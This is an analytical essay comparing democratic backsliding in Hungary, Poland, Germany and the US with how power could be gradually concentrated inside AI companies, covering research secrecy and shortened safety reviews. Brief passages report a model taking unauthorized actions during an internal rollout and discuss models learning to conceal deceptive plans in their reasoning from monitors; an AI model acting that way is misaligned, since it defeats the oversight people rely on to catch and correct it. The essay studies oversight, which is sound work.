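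In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele describes elected leaders who use their mandates to dismantle a constitutional system by law. The danger may not be obvious at first, because each measure is lawful or at least arguably so. Many countries have a fixed retirement age for judges, and in some, parliament helps choose who runs the courts. A government that lowers the retirement age just after its majority gains control of appointments can replace much of the judiciary within months, while the official who processes the pensions sees only a pension reform.

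In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) compared sixteen countries and concluded that incremental abuses split and disorient oppositions, because people disagree about whether the latest abuse is serious enough to fight.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution without anyone else's votes. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and Scheppele argues in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* that courts in such systems are the main check on the government, which leaves them exposed to attack.

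Civil servants lost protection first. A 2010 law let ministries dismiss government officials without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in early 2011, but by then ministries had been using it for months.

Parliament then lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, starting in 2012, which removed about a tenth of the country's judges, many of them senior. It also reorganized the Supreme Court as the Kúria and ended the term of the court's president, who had criticized the government's court reforms, three and a half years early. A new rule required candidates for the post to have spent five years as a judge in Hungary, which excluded him because most of his judicial career had been at the European Court of Human Rights. Parliament also elected the head of a new judicial office, who gained wide power over appointments.

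Some of the retired judges went to court and won. In November 2012 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the sudden change in retirement age was unlawful discrimination. The government still kept most of what it had gained, because many judges took compensation instead of returning, and those who returned did not automatically recover their leadership posts.

Organized objection came later, from the National Judicial Council, a supervisory body of judges elected by their peers. In 2019 the council asked parliament to remove the head of the judicial office over her handling of appointments, but the governing majority refused. In 2020 it opposed the choice of Zsolt András Varga as president of the Kúria, and parliament elected him anyway. Varga had sat on the Constitutional Court but had never worked as an ordinary judge.

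Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in the election of April 12, 2026, and that night called on senior officials and judges from the Orbán years to resign by May 31 (Dziennik.pl, *Magyar wzywa prezesa SN do natychmiastowej rezygnacji*). Magyar Nemzet's *Péterfalvi Attila* (2026) records some of the replies. Varga pointed out that the constitution gave him a nine-year term, which ends in 2030. Péter Polt, president of the Constitutional Court, called the demands political pressure. At a closed meeting on April 21, a fellow judge asked Polt to consider resigning, but the others did not debate the request because the court had no power over who held its presidency. They could have voted on whether he was unfit for office, but nobody proposed it.

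These are respectable reasons for staying. Fixed terms exist to protect judges from governments, including well-intentioned ones, which is also why Orbán was wrong to remove the Supreme Court's president early. But leaders who capture an institution can use those protections to keep their appointees in place after they lose power. Judges were unhappy that the new government expected them to remove their own leaders, according to *Nem örülnek a bírák, hogy az új kormány rájuk lőcsölné vezetőik eltávolítását* (Diószegi-Horváth, 2026).

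By December some judges were trying to do so. Amnesty International had reported that Varga twice appointed court leaders unlawfully, without open competition. The appointments had come to light only through changes in the Kúria's rules for allocating cases. On December 2 the National Judicial Council criticized the practice, and six of its members asked the head of state to consider starting Varga's removal, which would need a two-thirds vote in parliament. 444.hu's *Lemondtak Varga Zs. András emberei a Kúrián* (2026) reports that two of the appointees resigned the next day and that a third had already left. The two said they wanted to protect public trust in the court, and complained that the council's published opinion could unsettle people who rely on the court. Varga responded by calling an extraordinary meeting of all the Kúria's judges, according to Haász's *Rendkívüli teljes kúriai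 ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András* (2026).

The council's members had also objected in 2019, when the government could ignore them. The main change by 2026 was in who could act on the objection, so years of apparent acceptance among Hungarian judges are poor evidence that they had stopped seeing anything wrong.

### Germany in 1933

Germany's officials had much less time to adjust. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933. On February 28, after an arson attack on the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending basic liberties. On March 23 parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. Police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi storm troopers stood in the hall during the debate. The Act still received the two-thirds majority the constitution required, so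 officials could treat the laws that followed as valid.

On April 7, 1933, the German government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, and a companion law allowed it to disbar Jewish lawyers. Both laws exempted Jews who had fought at the front in the First World War, along with some others. The exemptions made the measures look limited, and colleagues who kept their jobs could tell themselves the worst had passed. Some were also promoted because of the dismissals. The government abolished the civil service exemptions in 1935. By then civil servants had sworn a new oath to Hitler personally.

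Officials had several reasons to stay. Many were conservatives who had never liked the republic, and many believed that a civil servant should serve any lawful government. They also had salaries and pensions to lose. Some said they stayed to prevent something worse. Many repeated this reason after 1945, when they had an obvious interest in being believed.

Few German officials refused openly. Friedrich von Prittwitz und Gaffron, the ambassador in Washington, resigned in March 1933, and no other German ambassador followed him. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge responsible for disabled people under legal guardianship, realized in 1940 that the state was killing his wards. He protested to the justice minister and forbade hospitals to move them without his consent. The ministry forced him out of his post but did not imprison him. Like the participants who stopped when Milgram's learner asked to be let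 out, Kreyssig refused when he knew that particular people were being harmed. He was also legally responsible for those people.

Germany is a weak test of gradual habituation because the decisive steps took less than three months and the regime was already sending opponents to concentration camps. Fear explains much of the silence. Scheppele (2025), in *Rights into Structures*, argues that today's legalistic autocrats, unlike the authoritarians of the last century, consolidate power by weakening checks and balances rather than by mass violations of human rights.

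### Poland after 2015

The Law and Justice party won Poland's presidency and parliament in 2015, but not the majority it needed to change the constitution. The president refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in others chosen by the new majority. The government then refused to publish some of the tribunal's rulings. In 2017 parliament gave itself the power to choose the judges who sit on the council that nominates new judges. A law that took effect in 2018 lowered the retirement age at the Supreme Court from 70 to 65, much as Hungary had done. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* may explain the resemblance. It describes leaders who borrow tactics from one another, which gives people elsewhere a chance to recognize the tactics early.

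Małgorzata Gersdorf, the Supreme Court's president, refused to retire, citing her six-year term under the constitution. She went to work in July 2018 while supporters gathered outside. In October the European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law forcing judges to retire, and parliament reinstated them by the end of the year. The judges' association Iustitia and other groups organized protests, helped colleagues facing discipline and sent evidence to European institutions. In January 2020 judges in robes marched through Warsaw against a bill to punish those who questioned the status of the new appointees. The bill became law the next month. A new disciplinary chamber suspended several judges, including Igor Tuleya, who had become a public face of the resistance.

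Many others adapted, and more than 2,000 judges accepted appointments or promotions through the altered nominating council. A young judge who turned down a promotion would have given up years of career progress, and someone else would have taken the post.

Law and Justice lost its majority in the election of October 2023. The judges had slowed its program, though they had not stopped it, and had preserved a public record of what the rules had been. Professional associations can resist, as Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* notes, but they do not control legislatures, so their efforts may not be enough. The leader's own mistakes also matter. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) compared democracies that survived such attacks with similar ones that did not, and found that the leaders who failed had made critical errors, including major policy blunders.

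Gersdorf could rely on constitutional text that her opponents in Poland lacked the votes to change. Orbán had the votes to change Hungary's constitution, and he changed the courts before most people had a precedent to compare his changes with. The comparison therefore does not prove that Polish judges were braver.

### How a retreat can make a leader more popular

Some leaders gain support when they attack democratic rules, even though most citizens dislike such attacks. Grillo and Prato (2021) built a mathematical model to explain why in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*. In the model, a leader first decides whether to challenge a democratic rule, and then how far to go. Citizens don't know how extreme the leader is, and they revise their expectations after the challenge but before its outcome. They judge the leader partly by whether the outcome is better or worse than those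 revised expectations.

For a citizen with no stake in the leader's policies, the final judgment of a leader who mounts a challenge is:

judgment = −d + η(e − d)

Here d is how far the leader goes, e is how far the citizen expected the leader to go, and η (eta) is the weight the citizen gives to relief or disappointment. A leader who never challenges the rule scores zero.

Suppose full escalation does harm of 1 and a partial retreat does harm of 0.2. If citizens think either is equally likely after a challenge, they expect harm of 0.6. When the leader partially retreats, he or she loses 0.2 for the real harm but gains 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from citizens' relief, which is weighted by η = 0.8. The leader ends up 0.12 better off than one who left the rule alone, though citizens have less protection than they started with. If citizens had been sure of the retreat, they would have felt no relief and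 the leader would have lost 0.2. The tactic therefore depends on citizens being unsure what the leader wants. It also works better when they care about democracy, since otherwise they would have nothing to fear.

In the model, most leaders dislike weakening democracy too, but some do it to gain popularity. Political polarization makes these challenges to democracy rarer, because people's opinions of the leader depend less on what the leader does, but it also makes the challenges that do occur more severe.

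Grillo and Prato offer several cases that fit their model. In August 2019, Boris Johnson's government obtained a five-week suspension of the British Parliament, which 46% of the public opposed and 30% supported. His net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. After the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson said he would respect the decision, and by the end of October his rating had reached +2%. This pattern matches the model, but a court forced the retreat, and voters were also reacting to the Brexit negotiations. In Poland, support for Law and Justice stayed stable despite the party's unpopular attempts to force judges into retirement.

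Staff could react to a leader in the same way. A chief executive might announce the closure of an internal safety board, then agree after complaints to keep it as an advisory body without its veto. Employees who had expected to lose the board might count this as a victory, because they would be comparing the result with the announced closure instead of with the board they had a month earlier.

### When people see the danger and still go along

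In a second model, from *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, citizens are not misled by their expectations. Luo and Przeworski (2023) ask why people who will suffer from a slow catastrophe don't react in time. Their citizens place no value on democracy for its own sake. They want good leaders and value elections as a way to replace bad ones. In each period the leader can take a step that makes removal harder, and citizens choose between the leader and a challenger who may be better or worse.

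Suppose each step adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the leader stays in office after losing the public's support. The chance that citizens who turn against the leader succeed in removing them then falls from 80% after one step to 20% after four. Citizens can foresee this, but replacing the leader now might mean accepting a worse one to keep the ability to choose later.

Luo and Przeworski find two ways a leader can dismantle a democracy. Under what they call populism, citizens like the leader so much that they knowingly let the leader remove checks on executive power. Under polarization, citizens oppose the leader whoever the challenger is, so the leader can stay in office only by weakening elections further. Democracy is safest when citizens find rival politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

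The populist route is a plausible danger at a company whose employees admire its chief executive. They might understand that each new power makes the chief executive harder to remove, and accept it because they believe a replacement would run the company worse or lose to a rival. More information about the steps would not change that judgment.

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews related models. In one by Chiopris and colleagues, voters face either a "closet autocrat", who wants power for its own sake, or an ideologue, who wants only a policy. Both may propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from the proposal which kind of leader they have. In another, by Howell and colleagues, a legislature or court lets the leader take extra authority because it might want someone to have that authority in an emergency. Refusing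 the leader's next request then leaves the authority already granted in place. A company board could find itself in this position if it lets its chief executive alone approve access to AI models during a security crisis.

In Miller's model, an opposition leader who would benefit from the incumbent's fall has a reason to exaggerate the threat, especially when citizens mobilize readily. Similarly, colleagues at an AI company may discount a warning about the chief executive if it comes from an executive who wants the job.

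### An experiment on the order of steps

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested how people respond as undemocratic steps accumulate. He asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a state governor who shared their party and policy views. The governor took six actions three months apart, and after each one participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor. One group saw actions that grew more harmful to democracy, from barring election officials from accepting outside funds to proposing to abolish a bipartisan election commission. A second group saw the same actions in reverse, a third in a mixed order, and a fourth saw actions that were controversial but not undemocratic.

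When the governor began with the mildest action, 30% of participants voted for removal after the first action, and 46% had done so after the second. When the governor began with the most severe action, 52% voted for removal after the first, and about 68% had done so after the second. By the sixth action, this difference had disappeared. In each of the three undemocratic sequences, 18% to 19% of participants never voted for removal, compared with 40% in the group that saw actions that were controversial but not undemocratic.

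Starting small therefore gave the governor more time but did not reduce the number of people who eventually objected. A real leader might use that time to make removal impossible, but in Yeung's experiment removal stayed equally easy throughout. Increasing severity gave the governor no clear advantage over the mixed order, so a leader may not need to plan the sequence carefully.

Starting with a severe action provoked the fastest backlash, which seems to count against Grillo and Prato's model. But Yeung did not design the experiment to test that model, and his governor never retreated, so each milder action was a further offense. Participants in an earlier survey had also rated the six actions as fairly similar in harm, with average ratings between 50 and 68 out of 100.

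Three in ten participants objected to the first and mildest step, which is an encouraging sign that insiders might notice. But participants had advantages that employees would lack. They read neutral descriptions of every action in one sitting, heard no justifications from the governor and could vote for removal without risk. Clayton, a political scientist at Stanford, suggests that real citizens are bad at anticipating power grabs, which lets leaders get away with undermining democracy.

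### Refusing and resigning in the United States

In February 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan faced a single, identifiable order from Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Part of Bove's reasoning was that the case was hindering Adams's help with immigration enforcement. Danielle Sassoon, whom the same administration had made acting head of the office weeks earlier, refused and resigned. She wrote to the attorney general that the order amounted to trading a dismissal for political help, which Bove and Adams's lawyers denied. Several other prosecutors also resigned, but others signed the request to dismiss the case. The resignations did not save the case, but they mattered because they made the dispute public before a judge ruled. In April, the judge dismissed the charges permanently so that the government could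 not revive them to put pressure on Adams.

These prosecutors had professional rules about when to drop a case, and a judge had to approve the result. They could also explain their objection in one sentence. An official asked to make the fortieth small exception to a rule would find it much harder to explain an objection.

Resignations are a poor measure of resistance because people leave for different reasons. More than 150,000 US federal employees accepted offers in 2025 to leave with several months' pay. Some objected to the administration, some feared dismissal and some had planned to retire. Once they left, they could no longer refuse an order or see what happened next inside their agencies. Hungarian and Polish judges who stayed could still write rulings, join the councils that supervised the courts and testify to how they had changed.

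### What carries over to an AI company

The Polish judges could appeal to a constitution that their opponents could not rewrite, and to a court that the government did not control. An AI company has no internal equivalent of either. Its leaders can often change internal policies on their own authority, and the board that supervises them may owe its seats to them. Employees can turn to courts, regulators and newspapers outside the company, but they have to supply the information, possibly in breach of confidentiality agreements.

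Employees who plan to outlast a chief executive also have no scheduled election to wait for, and may have no comparable date to expect. Voters ended Law and Justice's majority after eight years and Orbán's after sixteen, and people who had kept records and stayed in their posts then became useful.

AI researchers can leave their jobs more easily than judges can, at least while their skills are in demand. A judge who resigns gives up a profession that only the state can offer, while an engineer can join a competitor. Having this option makes refusal less frightening, but it may also lead objectors to leave sooner. High pay makes leaving harder, particularly when employees must stay for years to receive their shares.

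Hungary and Poland differ most from an AI company in the number of people each needs. Hungary replaced a tenth of its judges but still needed the rest to run its courts, and Poland could not staff its courts only with loyal newcomers. The remaining judges therefore had time to organize and some power to use when circumstances changed. A company that can replace its researchers with AI does not need to keep them.

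## From open publication to secrecy at AI companies

Judges in Hungary and Poland could read the laws that weakened their courts because parliaments publish laws, but employees of an AI company know only what the company tells them and what they see in their own work. Since 2019 the leading companies have told the public much less about how they build their models, and OpenAI has also restricted what its own teams can tell one another. The companies had ordinary reasons for this, mainly competition and the fear of theft, and the secrecy doesn't suggest that anyone is planning a power grab. Even so, secrecy between teams could hide one, and employees who are used to secrecy might not question further restrictions.

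### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in March 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman presented OpenAI partly as an answer to Google's purchase of DeepMind, which they described as dangerous corporate control of AI.

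Some of the founders already expected, in private, to publish less. Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and others in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the technology, and he thought it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI released the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued, so people who joined in the first two years had only the public promise to rely on.

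OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, brought the public position closer to the private one. OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter did not list competition as a reason to publish less, which makes it a useful standard for comparing later decisions.

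### From GPT-2 to hidden reasoning

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version. It held back the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. In August, two researchers from Brown University built and released their own copy. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it studied misuse. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

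In 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3's size and design. The company sold access to the model over the internet but did not release the weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, as well as the hardware and computing power used. OpenAI explained the omission in one sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications." Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, and said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong." Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI objected that outsiders could not judge where the model might be biased or unreliable without knowing what data it was trained on. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (October 2023), Rishi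 Bommasani used OpenAI as his example of the industry becoming less transparent.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but users saw only a summary. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model. Researchers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it is planning to deceive someone, but if they train the reasoning to look acceptable, the model may learn to conceal such plans. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the reasoning untrained, but did not want customers to read it in that state. The software developer Simon Willison called the decision a step backwards because he could no longer see how the model had handled his prompts. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with visible reasoning in January 2025, OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries.

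### Limits on unwelcome findings

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, meant to keep rivals from benefiting. *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* (Sherwood News) reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's models performed poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

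DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, said the decision ended "an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, later blamed commercial pressure for the decline in sharing and called it a shame but understandable.

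A similar dispute at OpenAI concerned research on AI's economic effects. Miles Brundage, who advised the company's leaders on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its economic researchers elsewhere in the company.

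Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. He told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. According to KultureGeek, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, defended its approach by saying that OpenAI was more than a research lab and took responsibility for AI's effects. All three reports derive from one Wired article that relied on unnamed sources, so they do not corroborate one another.

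Publishing GPT-4's design would have helped OpenAI's rivals, whereas figures on lost jobs would mainly have brought criticism. OpenAI had also said in its charter that it would share more policy research, and economic research of this kind is close to that. The dispute with Cunningham involved no technical secrets, but it may be a clearer break with the charter than the silence about GPT-4's design.

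Cunningham knew what OpenAI was not publishing because his own team had done the work. Employees elsewhere in the company might not have noticed that anything was being held back.

### Secrecy between teams

A company can keep a secret from the public while its whole staff knows it. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's designs from an internal discussion forum. Executives told employees about the theft at a company meeting that April, but the public learned of it from the press more than a year later. Until then, employees could ask questions about the breach, but outsiders could not hold the company to account for it.

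Restrictions between teams more directly affect whether staff would recognize a gradual power grab. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that by July 2025 OpenAI was using "information tenting", in which only people formally admitted to a project may see its materials or discuss it. Even senior employees could not see one another's projects, and some teams complained that this slowed their work. OpenAI had developed o1 under these rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes restrictions on access to code, data and even conversations. OpenAI reportedly tightened security after accusing DeepSeek of copying its models, though it said it was not responding to any particular breach.

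In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer who left the company in 2025 called it "a very secretive place". The engineer couldn't tell anyone in detail what the work involved, and described several Slack workspaces, each with its own permissions. News about the company regularly appeared in the press before it was announced internally. An employee used to learning about OpenAI from journalists would have little reason to be alarmed when a neighboring team told them nothing.

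An example with invented numbers shows what such walls could do. Suppose a power grab at a company of 500 people leaves five unusual traces, and anyone who knows about three of them would become suspicious. If each person has an even chance of seeing each trace, about 250 people will see enough. If the walls reduce that chance to one in ten, only about four will. Even then, if five people from different teams compare what they have seen, there is about a one-in-three chance that together they know about at least three traces. Limits on access therefore do much less to prevent suspicion when people can still talk. Five people from the same team would learn less from each other because they would tend to have seen the same traces.

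Staff at OpenAI could evidently still debate a sensitive subject across ranks, despite the company's internal secrecy. In the summer of 2026, the safety researcher Mikita Balesni sent a proposal about new model designs to a Slack channel with two dozen employees, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni later discussed a similar proposal of his own with a senior executive and a board member, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But OpenAI afterwards fired Balesni and two colleagues for what it called mishandling sensitive information, which they deny.

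Most of the evidence about secrecy between teams concerns OpenAI, and the clearest evidence dates from 2025. Much less is public about how Anthropic and Google DeepMind restrict information internally. Reporting from 2026 deals mainly with what companies tell outsiders, so it cannot establish whether secrecy between teams has increased since 2025.

### Measuring the trend

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that can support many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell sharply after rising in 2024. That edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution about the fall because the criteria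 had changed.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers collected public information | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Companies submitted reports, which could include new disclosures | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the rest | Revised 100, some of them stricter |

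Each change of method could have moved the average even if no company had changed its practices. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators because the researchers asked for it. In 2025, only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The 2025 edition also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine averaged about 49, so much of the apparent fall from 58 came from adding these four.

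Some of the decline is harder to attribute to changes in scoring. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Google lost 6 and Anthropic 5. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, a withdrawal of information that scoring changes cannot explain. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, became more open, and IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history.

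Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) describes a similar trend in another Stanford report, the 2026 AI Index. According to the article, developers rarely share training code, and they most often released the models tracked in 2025 through an interface that limits how people can use them.

The total score is a poor guide to whether anyone could detect a power grab, because many indicators cover subjects such as water use and data licensing. A company could raise its total by publishing its energy use while revealing nothing about who controls its computers. The few more relevant indicators in the 2025 edition cover whether a company discloses how it divides computing power among its teams, organizes its staff and protects whistleblowers.

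### The case for secrecy

An AI company that published everything would be reckless, because some information is dangerous to release. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. AI companies do face theft. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI supercomputers. Publishing detailed instructions for making a model better at designing pathogens or breaking into computers could also do harm.

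Hassabis saw another possible benefit in the retreat from open research. He told Albergotti that it was among the things slowing AI down, and that "it may be a good thing" if progress was slower. Employees of other labs told Albergotti that secrecy made little difference, because researchers change jobs so often that companies might as well publish. A researcher who changes employers can bring along knowledge of a training technique, but is less likely to know who approved an unusual access request on another team.

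Companies also disclose some things that they did not in 2015. OpenAI published GPT-4 with a system card, a report on the model's dangers and how the company had tried to reduce them. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for new general-purpose models, which is part of what OpenAI withheld in 2023. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

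OpenAI has described failures that happened before a model's public release. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one case, OpenAI halted a limited internal rollout after a model took unauthorized actions that earlier tests had not predicted. In November 2026, Pachocki published figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), Altman said he hoped this transparency would help the field agree on common limits.

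These disclosures are valuable, but in most of them the company decides what outsiders can check. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish the results of their safety tests but often omit the details others would need to repeat the tests.

The argument from danger also does not apply to everything that companies withhold. Mint reports that the leading labs declined to tell a columnist how many people they employed on safety. An outside firm estimated 373 across four companies with more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but gave no figures of their own. A rival might learn something about strategy from a headcount, but nobody could use it to steal a model or build a weapon.

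Model designs are the hardest case. Balesni and his colleagues worried about designs that would let a model reason longer while writing down fewer steps. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers, but its own researchers could read it. If a model did more of its reasoning internally, researchers would be unable to read that part either. Whether a model works this way is commercially sensitive and also among the most important facts about its safety. Anthropic told its employees that they could share information with METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, but excluded "model architectures" because of the danger of leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes arguments and redactions where trade secrets overlap with evidence about risk.

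### Whether each closure became the next baseline

The charter makes it possible to judge OpenAI's decisions by something other than the decision before.

| Decision | Stated reason | Does the charter allow for it? | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the full GPT-2 (2019) | Misuse | Yes | Yes, after nine months |
| Omitting GPT-4's design and training (2023) | Competition and safety | Only the safety reason | No |
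| Hiding o1's reasoning (2024) | User experience, competition and monitoring | Only the monitoring reason | Partly |
| Reported caution about economic findings (2025) | OpenAI's wider role in the world | No, it points toward more sharing | Unclear |

Several facts count against normalization of deviance as the explanation. Sutskever foresaw the move to secrecy in 2016 and OpenAI warned the public of it in 2018, so the founders partly planned it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after studying the risk, and in August 2025 it published the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2. Outsiders objected at every step, so they had not stopped noticing. Growing competition could also have led to the same decisions even if everyone had judged each one afresh.

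The companies' reasons for secrecy changed in a way that fits normalization better. When OpenAI first withheld work, it defended the decision as a temporary experiment and published follow-up reports on it. Four years later it withheld much more and explained why in one sentence, which listed competition first. DeepMind's limits on publication became public only because scientists talked to a newspaper. The companies seem to have needed less justification each time, though this could also be because the commercial reasons had become too obvious to need explaining.

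Better evidence would come from documents like NASA's, in which managers justified one decision by citing the previous one. No such document from an AI company appears to have become public. Another test is whether a company publishes what it withheld once its reason for withholding it has weakened. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but OpenAI does not appear to have published its design. The company might fear that the old design would reveal methods it still uses, and an employee could reasonably ask whether it would.

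On this evidence, competition explains the individual decisions better than habituation does, but habituation may explain why later decisions needed so little defense. Some people kept their original expectations of the company. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab". In mid-2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Better offers elsewhere explain some of the departures, but Nolan also reports frustration with the new publication rules. When people who joined before the change leave, a company has fewer employees who remember the earlier practice.

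Employees who disliked OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 could cite what the company's charter says about publishing and ask why competition had become a reason for secrecy. The charter doesn't cover what teams may tell one another, so an employee who discovers new limits on information about a neighboring project can only compare them with the limits already in place.

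## Compressed and bypassed safety reviews

Employees have a better standard for judging safety reviews than for judging secrecy between teams, because AI companies publish rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Reporters and former staff have described several reviews since 2022 that a company shortened or bypassed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened parts of their rules. But both companies also held models back in 2026, so not all the changes have been toward less caution.

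### How a review works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such process. It covers three capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research so much that people lose control of it.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests, having chosen in advance a score on each that suggests the model may be dangerous. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model is below the danger threshold, decide that it has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, work by outside assessors and experts' attempts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report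 on how harm could happen and how well the planned safeguards would prevent it. The group then advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision while a board committee oversees them.

Leaders could weaken a review without breaking any of these rules. The framework sets no minimum time for testing. If the automated scores stay low, the advisory group can stop there. A new version of a model needs no full review if staff see no plausible chance of it reaching a threshold that earlier safeguards don't cover. Leaders can also reject the group's advice.

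Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The employee could then compare the advice with what the company launched. But the summary might not include how long the tests took, and someone who trusted the process would have little reason to ask for it.

### Three reported cases

In the earliest case, Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, a joint board with OpenAI that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not approved it.

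OpenAI's directors seem to have learned about the breach from someone other than their chief executive, Sam Altman. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the article, the directors found that Altman "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues", including a breach of the safety board's protocols, probably the Indian test.

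The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had given its staff about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before launching it that May, and had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

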